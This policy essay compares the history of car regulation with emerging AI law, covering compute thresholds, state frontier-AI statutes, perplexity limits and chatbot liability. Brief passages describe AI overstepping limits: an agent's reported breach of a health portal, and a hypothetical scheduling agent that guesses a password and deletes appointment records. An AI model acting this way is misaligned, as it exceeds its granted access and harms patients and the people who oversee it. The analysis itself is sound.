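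In 2012 Seattle reduced or removed its parking requirements in the areas best served by public transport. *Parking Policy* (Gabbe, Pierce and Clowers, 2020) looked at 868 residential developments there over the following five years. Developers built 40 percent less parking than the old rules would have required, or about 18,000 fewer spaces, and saved an estimated $537 million. Neither study shows how many extra homes the reforms produced, or whether tenants received any of the savings. Since 2023 California has barred cities from imposing most parking minimums within half a mile of a major public transport stop.

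### Did the law follow the drivers?

Shill argues more broadly that the United States depends on cars by law as well as by choice. He argues that rules on traffic, land use, tax, insurance and injuries all lower the price of driving by passing some of its costs to other people. In *The Future of Law and Transportation*, Shill (2021) adds that doubtful decisions from the early days of mass motoring were written into law and made difficult to challenge, which is close to saying that they are locked in.

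Speed cameras are one of his better examples, because the law in most of the country hindered a measure that seems to work. He cites a 2017 federal safety study which found that seven states banned or restricted the cameras by law and another 28 had no law authorising them. New York City could at first use cameras only near some schools, and only to ticket drivers going at least 10 mph over the limit. Even so, speeding at those places during school hours fell by 63 percent, and injuries fell by 17 percent.

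But legislators who refuse to allow cameras may be doing what drivers want. Shill himself cites surveys in which Americans disapprove of speeding but admit to doing it. Much of his argument has the same problem. He concedes that popular preferences and policy came before the law, and that the law's role is "not primary", but he does not estimate how much less Americans would drive under different rules.

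The sums he does give are modest. According to a favourable review in Jotwell, he puts the indirect costs a typical household pays towards driving at $1,012 to $1,488 a year. That is a lot for a household without a car, but much less than it costs to run one, so these indirect costs can't be the main reason most families own a car.

Writers who emphasise demand usually point to Los Angeles. Dawid (2016), in *The Inevitable Rise of the Auto and Fall of the Streetcar*, summarises an argument that people who could afford cars found driving easier than taking the streetcar. The American Conservative's *Debunking the Los Angeles Streetcar Myth* argues that any public will to save the streetcars was gone before the great suburban expansion after the Second World War. Both accounts plausibly explain why people bought cars, but not why a restaurant in Columbus now needs 34 parking spaces.

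Repeal is a better way to tell the two explanations apart. If a rule only reflects what people want, abolishing it should change very little. When Buffalo abolished its parking requirement, that was roughly true of single-use buildings, whose developers still provided plenty of parking. But mixed-use developers cut parking by half as soon as they could, so the rule had been forcing them to build parking that the market did not want. Shill seems to be right about parking in dense neighbourhoods and less so elsewhere. There is no comparable evidence for fault liability or street rules.

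### Countries with similar cars and different rules

Widespread car ownership has not led to the same rate of road deaths everywhere. Canada and Australia, like the United States, built many of their suburbs around the car. Yet Shill reports that Canada had 51.9 road deaths per million people in 2018, compared with 112.5 in the United States, and that Australia's rate was also less than half the American one. He gives still lower figures for France (48.4), Japan (31), Britain (27.6) and Sweden (21.5).

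He concludes that reliance on cars cannot by itself explain the American death rate. That seems right, though Americans also drive further each year than people in most of these countries, which accounts for some of the gap. The figures are less helpful for deciding which rules matter. Britain kept the fault rule, like most American states, and its death rate is about a quarter of the American one. Germany has had strict liability for more than a century, and its roads are more dangerous than Britain's. The rule on who pays after a crash is probably not what makes British roads safer.

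Britain has no general law against jaywalking, so pedestrians may cross almost any road except a motorway wherever they like. They still mostly keep to the pavement, much as Americans do, and drivers expect them to. Fast traffic seems to have cleared people from the road without fines. American jaywalking laws were therefore probably not what kept the streets for cars, and repealing them will not return the streets to pedestrians.

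### Why some rules were easier to change

Most of the rules that lawmakers managed to change could be changed for newcomers without affecting anyone else. The British Act of 1896 exempted light cars and kept the old limits for traction engines. The American safety standards of the 1960s applied to new cars, so owners did not have to rebuild the cars they already had. When Buffalo repealed its parking minimums, new buildings could have less parking and existing car parks could stay. A country cannot switch sides of the road this way, because new drivers cannot keep right while everyone else keeps left.

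This may matter more than how much people have already invested. American cities have spent enormous sums on parking, and residents often defend parking requirements, but dozens of cities have dropped them since 2017. The car parks built under these requirements will last much longer than the requirements.

Fault liability is one of two rules that don't fit this explanation. A state could replace it for future accidents without disturbing existing claims, yet most states have kept it. Organised opposition and the disappointing results of no-fault insurance explain that better than any difficulty in switching.

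Jaywalking laws fit the idea of path dependence even less well. By the late twentieth century hardly anyone made money from them, and repealing them required no new equipment, but most American cities kept them for nearly a hundred years. The recent repeals came after campaigners linked jaywalking laws to how police treat Black pedestrians. Until then, few legislators had reason to look at the laws.

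## How far does the comparison between cars and AI hold?

AI laws are getting far more attention than jaywalking laws did. By February 2026, legislators had introduced more than 300 AI bills in the US Congress and about 1,200 in the states, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). But AI and the early car are similar enough that some of the resulting rules could become hard to change.

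Cars and AI can both harm people who never chose to use them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses several AI incidents, including an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. The portal's users had as little say in this as a pedestrian has in a driver's speed. Such people are scattered and rarely know in advance that they will be harmed, so they seldom organise to change a bad rule.

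Legislators also have to write rules before they know the effects, while the industry is growing. Motordom became a political force only in the 1920s, some twenty years after the first state motor laws. AI companies and investors have moved faster. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants lighter regulation, had raised more than $140 million with its affiliates by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, told CNBC that settling the rules was urgent because it was "still the early innings" of the technology, which suggests that the industry expects early rules to matter.

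### Where AI differs from the car

Millions of people drove cars, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a 2023 article that attributed most model development to five firms. A regulator can watch five companies more easily than the British police could watch every motorist, and large companies can pay for more of the harm they cause than the uninsured drivers of the 1920s could. Smith, the law professor who wrote about the Geneva Convention, sees a similar concentration emerging in automated driving. In *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI* (2023), he writes that "companies drive vehicles" and that centralization may matter more than automation.

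But five companies can organise against a rule faster than millions of drivers can. The number of companies may also grow. Lindsey reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model for about $6.3 million, and that R1 beat leading models from only a few months earlier on one benchmark.

Companies can also change AI software remotely. A carmaker that finds a defect has to get owners to bring their cars in, and Cincinnati's speed governors would have needed a device in every car. A company that runs a model on its own computers can alter it for every user at once. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to draft AI safety rules that included a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Remote control should make AI rules easier to change, but it doesn't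 work on models that people have already downloaded.

The effect of AI's pace on lock-in is harder to predict. Britain's 1865 definition of a locomotive took about twenty years to become absurd, and a technical definition of AI could become absurd in two. Lawmakers might then drop it before anyone had built a business around it. But people are also adopting AI quickly, so they could come to depend on a rule sooner than typists came to depend on the QWERTY keyboard.

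A more serious difference is the possible size of the harm. Car crashes were frequent and mostly small, so insurers and reformers could count them and adjust. If an AI system caused a disaster too large for any company to pay for, legislators could not learn from a long series of smaller ones. A strict rule may then be justified even if it proves hard to repeal, whereas for cars such a rule was mostly a nuisance. People disagree about how likely such a disaster is. Vermeer's RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) noted that descriptions of catastrophic AI risk were less detailed than those of nuclear war.

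AI also depends much less on fixed space than cars do, so governments can change a rule on testing models without rebuilding cities. Data centres and power lines are an exception, because they are expensive and stay in place for decades. WYSU (2026) reports public unease about AI's effect on energy bills and a demonstration at the Utah Capitol in May against a planned data centre. Decisions about where to build data centres and who pays for their power may last longer than most AI laws.

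### Can the industry outgrow its regulators?

Most of these differences make AI rules technically easier to change than car rules. Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), describes a race between policymakers and a new interest group. The argument is verbal, without equations or estimates:

1. People learn what harm a technology does mainly by using it.
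2. The more they use it, the larger the industry grows.
3. As the industry grows, it gains political power.
4. By the time policymakers know which rule they want, the industry may be able to block it.

As in Arthur's table, waiting makes the better choice more expensive, but here the cost that rises is political.

Callander adds that politics can lock in a technology. The first companies in the market gain influence first and can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later companies expect this and copy that approach, so nobody explores the others. Callander considers this worse than ordinary lock-in, in which the leading technology at least improves with practice.

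The argument assumes that laboratory testing cannot reveal most of the harm, and that market power turns into political power. The first assumption is plausible for effects on society, but less so for some dangerous abilities, which companies can look for before release. Callander says the second depends on numbers (how many votes the industry and its suppliers can deliver), message (how sympathetic the public is), money, and coverage (whether the votes are in places where they count).

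Motordom did well on all four. It had money and a popular product, and there were motorists almost everywhere. Its political power helped delay regulation of car design for decades, but a scandal and good evidence overcame it in 1966.

The AI industry has plenty of money but a less sympathetic public. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future won their primaries, but a group can improve its record by backing people who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI campaign groups changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the groups backed lost in November, including their largest general election bet. Candidates lose for many reasons, so this is only modest evidence against Callander.

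The industry is also divided over regulation. Fortune (2026) reported in June that groups favouring lighter regulation had spent $22 million on the year's elections, while groups favouring stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million. Anthropic supported more regulation and OpenAI less. Callander had hoped for a split like this, because companies reveal what they know when they lobby against each other. He suggested encouraging such splits by keeping the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts with the most jobs and the most public sympathy.

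He also suggests making an independent agency responsible for regulating AI before the industry becomes strong. Creating an agency may not be enough, though, since NHTSA retreated from setting standards to relying on recalls.

### Other technologies, other lessons

Vermeer compares AI with four technologies, using characteristics that affect how governments can control them:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
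|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column describes genetic engineering in the 1970s. He concludes that the right model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI remains expensive and needs hardware that governments can track, nuclear controls are a useful guide. If AI turns out to pose little risk, the internet is a better guide. If AI is dangerous and cheap to build, he prefers the example of genetic engineering.

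Nuclear controls were strict and many have lasted, so they suggest the opposite lesson from the early speed limits. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Governments agreed on the danger and could track the materials.

Car history also has no real parallel to the voluntary pause in genetic engineering. In the 1970s scientists stopped some experiments, and about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to agree on safeguards before the work resumed. Pausing was easier for a small group of researchers who broadly agreed about the risks. When campaigners called for a pause in AI development in 2023, even many of the signatories ignored it.

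The export rules for encryption were more like the parking rules. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, then dropped most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996. But engineers had built weak "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, where it was still causing security problems decades later. Like Buffalo's car parks, the weak encryption outlasted the rule that produced it. So software can be hard to change, especially when many organisations depend on the same standard.

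In Lindsey's history of steamboats, the law regulated the machines first and the people operating them later, the reverse of American car law. In 1838 Congress required inspections of hulls and boilers but did not define "safe", and local judges chose the inspectors. Congress set detailed standards and began licensing pilots and engineers in 1852, 33 days after a fire on the *Henry Clay* killed at least seventy people. The *Sultana* exploded in 1865 with more than 2,400 people aboard, killing over 1,700. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service, which could also limit passenger numbers.

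The first steamboat law was weak, but it did not keep Congress from strengthening it later. Each steamboat disaster killed many people at once and made national news, while car crashes killed more people in total but usually one or two at a time. If AI accidents are large and visible, weak early AI rules may be easier to strengthen than the car rules were.

Lindsey's account of the food laws of 1906 fits Callander better. The largest meatpackers opposed federal inspection until a scandal damaged their sales. They then supported it, as long as taxpayers paid for it, and the law made it harder for smaller firms to compete. Early car law has no clear example of large firms supporting a rule that put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

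Brookings compares AI with telecommunications. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress tried to create competition by controlling how dominant companies treated their rivals, instead of predicting which technology would win. Brookings recommends the same approach for AI, where a few companies could control the chips, computing power and models that others need. It wants an expert agency to ensure that competitors get fair access. But by Brookings's own account, "scale won" after 1996 and much of the old AT&T telephone monopoly came back together, so the Act illustrates market concentration better than it shows how to prevent it.

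Another Brookings article argues that regulating AI itself is like regulating the wind, and that governments should deal with its effects instead. The history of cars is a counterexample, since some of the largest safety gains came from changing the car itself.

### Choosing the convenient example

People use car history to argue for both more and less AI regulation, usually by picking different parts of it. Lindsey and AEI use the 1865 Red Flag Act to argue for regulatory restraint. An opinion writer in DC Journal asks whether policymakers are "red flagging" the next great innovation and blames the Act on fear of the automobile, although Benz did not patent his car until two decades after it passed.

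*Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) uses General Motors' investigation of Nader to argue that industries still respond to safety rules by denying harm and attacking critics. In 2019, the computer scientist Lexing Xie hoped that it would not take a record number of casualties to bring in AI rules, as it did for Britain's 1934 speed limit. Others cite pedestrians' loss of the street to cars as a warning about AI. Scientific American's *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident* says that the car industry invented the term "jaywalking", which oversimplifies the history.

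Writers also disagree about whether the states or Congress should regulate AI. A Fast Company column opposes federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones. It credits early state laws with making cars safer, citing a fall from over 33 deaths per 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to 1.6 today. But roads and medical care also improved over that century, and federal standards were introduced. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* uses the more recent debate over driverless cars to argue for national rules.

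Many of these writers seem to have chosen the example after reaching their conclusion. Miller (2026), in *The Jaywalking Analogy Is Making Us Stupid*, complains that people who write about cities do this. He had argued that pedestrians in San Francisco were stepping in front of Waymo's driverless taxis because they knew the cars would stop. A critic compared his argument to the jaywalking campaigns of the 1920s, and Miller says the critic did so without examining the evidence. What happened in the 1920s cannot show whether Miller is right about the taxis.

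Vermeer says he chose his four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. This makes the study useful to those people, but it leaves out histories that nobody was citing.

### What one history can support

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some acknowledge that nobody can rerun history to see what a different choice would have led to, that there is only one case, and that the surviving record may be biased.

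Relying on a single case is less of a problem for cars than for the atomic bomb, because dozens of states and countries wrote their own car rules. Georgia and Florida treated car owners differently, and Buffalo's builders behaved differently after the city repealed its parking minimums. These comparisons are decent evidence about how car rules worked. They cannot show how likely an AI rule is to last, because they all involve cars and historians probably study rules that are more unusual or longer-lived than most.

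Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when two technologies differ. It can supply concepts, help people anticipate mistakes and show them options they had not considered. Car history can help with AI in these ways without being a forecast. For example, it is a reason to ask who has started to earn money from a new rule, what they have built around it, and whether a legislature could change it for new AI models without changing it for existing ones.

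## Which AI rules being written now could become hard to change?

Most AI safety rules are too new for anyone to have built a business around them. The main rules for the most capable models are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and three American state laws: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect in January 2027. Under all four laws, whether a model is covered depends partly on how much computing went into it.

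### Which companies the rules cover

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and gives its developer extra duties. The three states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model using more computing power than a set threshold. Such a company must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds.

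Developers seldom publish how much computing they use to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate how many models cross each threshold. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold by June 2025, and the number must be higher now. Fewer had reached the states' threshold by then. Anthropic's Claude 3.7, a leading model in early 2025, reportedly took just under 10^26 operations to train.

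A threshold can also drift after legislators set it. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model of that size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If the cost fell by the same proportion each year, the two tests would work out like this:

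| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10^26 operations ($ million) | 155 | 112 | 81 | 59 | 43 | 31 |
| Operations that $100 million buys (× 10^26) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

In 2024 and 2025, any model above 10^26 operations would also have cost more than $100 million, so only the operations test mattered. From 2026, the cost test would have determined which models the bill covered. By 2029, a developer could have trained a model three times as large as the one legislators had in mind without coming under the law. The bill would still have covered the largest models, as long as companies kept spending more on them.

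Falling prices would have weakened the rule without a vote, much as inflation weakened California's $15,000 insurance minimum. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but not the dollar figure. The agency could have exempted more models, but it could not have restored coverage of those whose cost fell below that figure.

An early draft avoided part of this problem by covering any model likely to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies objected. Without it, a developer that finds a way to train more efficiently can build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold.

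New York first copied the use of two tests together to decide which AI models to regulate. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the RAISE Act originally covered only models that met thresholds of both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Legislators later replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law.

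SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold will probably cover more companies as prices rise and the industry grows, because it is not adjusted for inflation. But it leaves out a small company that trains a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in the Act that such companies may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

Companies below the revenue line gain the most from keeping it where it is. Coordination between the states also favours the existing numbers, but only weakly, because a company can satisfy all three states by obeying the strictest. Britain and France's rules on which side of the road to drive on can't be reconciled this way, since neither side is stricter. A legislature could also change either number for future models without disturbing existing ones, so neither number seems especially likely to become locked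 in.

### What developers have to do

The three state laws have similar requirements, often in the same words. The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
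| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

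All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They require safety frameworks to cover the same ten topics. They also share a clause under which a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

The small differences make the copying easy to trace. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Illinois used California's wording here, but took its 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement from New York. The annual audit was its own addition.

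California had also considered audits. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, one version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. A later California Legislature analysis records that the bill's maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York and Illinois then adopted California's compromise figure of $1 million for first violations.

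The Uniform Vehicle Code spread from state to state in much the same way, and states that copied it still added to it. Illinois enacted its audit requirement only about six months after SB 53 took effect, and with little resistance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

The Daily Herald reports that at the signing, the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it with the safeguards governments had built for cars, electricity and air travel. He said governments had neither banned any of these technologies nor taken a hands-off approach to them. That oversimplifies the history of cars, since Graubünden banned them and American lawmakers did not regulate their design for decades.

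Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The wording of the three laws supports the first view, although a company operating in all three states will have to deal with three agencies.

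### Who would defend these duties

Large developers have good reasons to keep the safety frameworks. According to SB 53, the major companies were already publishing them voluntarily, so the law mostly requires what they were already doing. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) notes that leading firms have an incentive to secure rules that protect their position against newcomers. That incentive matters less here because the $500 million threshold exempts most newcomers from writing a framework.

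None of the three laws sets a safety standard that models must meet. A state can fine a large developer for breaking a framework the developer wrote itself, which gives the developer a reason to promise little. A developer can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

This could create a habit of thought like the one that protected carmakers before 1966. Officials who spend years checking whether companies have published and followed their frameworks may come to treat that as the whole of AI safety. However, each law requires the state to issue a regular report or recommendations, which could lead to changes.

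Incident reporting is more like the number plate. It costs little and should help officials notice problems that several companies share, so it may last simply because it is useful. Companies are most likely to defend the secrecy of the reports. All three states exempt them from their public records laws, and the public will see only anonymised summaries. The rules on new models are more open. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California makes developers publish information on their own websites, whereas similar duties under the EU's Act involve disclosure to regulators.

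Illinois's audit requirement is the most likely of these duties to become locked in, because it will create a group of firms that earn money from it. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to decide whether a model is safe. If Illinois later wanted state inspectors to test models directly, the audit firms would have a reason to object, much as insurers once objected to compulsory insurance. Developers might join them, since they would already have organised their records around the audits.

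New York's AI law sets up an office to run its scheme and charges large developers for the cost. This gives the state a reason to keep the scheme, much as registration fees gave states a reason to keep number plates, but a weaker one because New York's charge only covers expenses.

### Whether Congress takes over

Congress could override most of these state rules with a single law. California's SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 in turn overrides new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois likewise reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

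The states have also prepared for a federal law that works alongside theirs. Officials in California and New York may let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, if the federal rules are at least as strict. Illinois offers a wider exemption, but only if the federal rules also require equivalent independent audits. This stops developers from avoiding the audits by choosing weaker federal rules, but a federal law could still pre-empt the audit requirement.

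The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike it down or Congress to override it. MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws in California and New York might better withstand a pre-emption challenge. Matching laws weaken the complaint that companies face a different rule in every state, but they also give Congress a ready-made text, which it could enact nationally while forbidding states to go further.

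Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

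The court requirement could matter as much as the pre-emption clause. If an AI regulator had to prove that a disaster was imminent before anything had gone wrong, it would face the same shortage of real-world evidence that hurt NHTSA in its early court cases.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed broader principles for legislation, including testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

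Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need President Trump's signature. One possible bargain would give Democrats a national safety law and the administration an end to separate state rules. Such a bargain can be hard to reopen, because each side risks losing the part it wanted.

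Pre-emption is probably the most serious lock-in risk among the current proposals. If states cannot try different rules, nobody can find out which work better, as people could when Georgia and Florida had different rules on car owners' liability. Developers would benefit from a single set of rules and would have to defend it in only one place. The clause's scope also matters a lot. A clause like the one in the 1966 car safety law would apply only where a federal standard existed, while a broader one could stop states from regulating AI risks that Congress had not addressed.

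A strong federal law could still be better than the state laws it replaced, and it would protect people in the states that have passed nothing. But Congress might find it hard to correct any mistakes in it.

### What to measure

Compute thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model, but some people in the industry would rather measure the model's performance. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development that would use perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

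Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If it typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model might give it a probability of one in eight, for a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. Lower is better for both.

Under the proposal, each company would promise not to pass a common limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

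Perplexity has an advantage over counting training operations because a model that predicts text unusually well has a low perplexity even if it was trained with little compute. A rule based on perplexity would therefore close the gap that California opened when it removed the clause on equally capable models from SB 1047. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone because much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

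Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which it learns to solve problems and write code through rewards.

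This can put models in the wrong order. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the scores that Kaplan compared, which come from Anthropic's own measure of overall ability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score for overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

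A limit based on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The state laws avoid this mistake because operations used for reinforcement learning count toward their threshold of 10^26. Replacing compute with perplexity would therefore close one gap in the rules, but the new limit would miss capability gained through reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also argued that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. He worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic says flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

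He suggested tracking three things alongside loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people are worried about, but harder to measure the same way at every company.

A perplexity limit could become hard to change because it is convenient, as happened with the 85th-percentile method for setting speed limits. Companies would need to test their models on the same text to compare them, and after several years of results they would be reluctant to start again with a new measure. Those that got most of their progress from reinforcement learning would have another reason to keep it.

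No law uses perplexity yet, so the proposal is still easy to change. Using several measures from the start would make it easier to drop one later.

### Rules that have already changed

Some AI rules have already proved easier to change than the law of car accidents. Schiff writes that European policymakers worked quickly to adapt their approach after generative AI suddenly became popular in late 2022, but expects major updates to be harder now that the AI Act is law. The EU has nevertheless postponed parts of the Act, including many of its rules for high-risk uses of AI, which were due to apply from August 2026.

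New York changed its law even faster. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says that the governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The amendment replaced the original text nine months before the law was due to take effect.

These changes show that passing a law does not lock it in. They are weaker evidence about whether a law stays easy to change once people rely on it, because New York changed its law before companies had to comply, and the EU mostly gave companies more time. Companies seldom fight a delay, though those that have already paid to comply may be less keen on it. Illinois's audits will be a better test. The state can still redesign them fairly easily during 2027, before auditors have regular clients to lose.

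## Who will pay when AI causes harm?

The state laws on frontier models let a state fine a developer, but the fines do not go to anyone a model has injured. An injured person still has to sue, and courts face much the same choice they once faced over cars. They can treat an AI system as an ordinary thing, whose maker or operator pays only if careless, or they can make the maker or operator pay regardless of fault, as Germany did for cars in 1909.

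Most of the current American suits also use a rule that lies in between. The maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful, but the victim has to prove the defect. This rule covers products and not services, so it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as a product. That classification matters less than it may seem, because in many states a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and this test is close to asking whether the designer was careless.

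### One accident, three possible payers

An AI accident can involve a developer that trains a model, a deployer that builds it into a product, and a user who gives it a task. Suppose a clinic asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment at a hospital. The hospital's system denies the agent access, so the agent guesses a password, gets in and deletes the day's appointment list. As a result, another patient misses urgent treatment and suffers $100,000 of harm.

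| | Pays under a fault rule if | Pays under the defective product rule if |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic (user) | It gave the agent more access than it needed, or ignored warnings | It does not pay, because it did not sell the agent |
| Software company (deployer) | It took too little care to keep the agent out of other systems | The agent's design was defective |
| Model developer | It knew the model tended to get around barriers and did not fix it or warn anyone | The model was a defective component |

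Under full strict liability, the law would specify in advance who pays, and the patient would only have to show that the agent caused the harm.

Under the fault rule, suppose a jury assigns 20 percent of the blame to the clinic, 50 percent to the software company and 30 percent to the developer, and the software company is bankrupt. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, the patient collects $50,000 of the $100,000. In a state where the patient can collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault, the developer will probably end up paying most of it. That difference comes from general injury law, not from anything specific to AI.

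### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known American ruling came from a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Florida boy. He killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that strict product liability could not apply because its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

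On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product where claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Under this distinction, a missing age check could be a defect, but the plot of a chatbot's story could not. A chatbot's habit of agreeing with its users will be harder to classify, because it comes from the chatbot's design but shows only in what the chatbot writes.

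The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected them. Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* that Conway found they had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model count as speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that chatbot output is protected, and that this protection would probably defeat most injury claims, including negligence. If higher courts accept that argument, it will hardly matter whether a chatbot is a product.

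Conway also refused to rule out Google's liability. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* explains that Garcia's case treated Google partly as the maker of a component, because the app contained Google's language model. A developer could therefore face claims over a product that another company sold.

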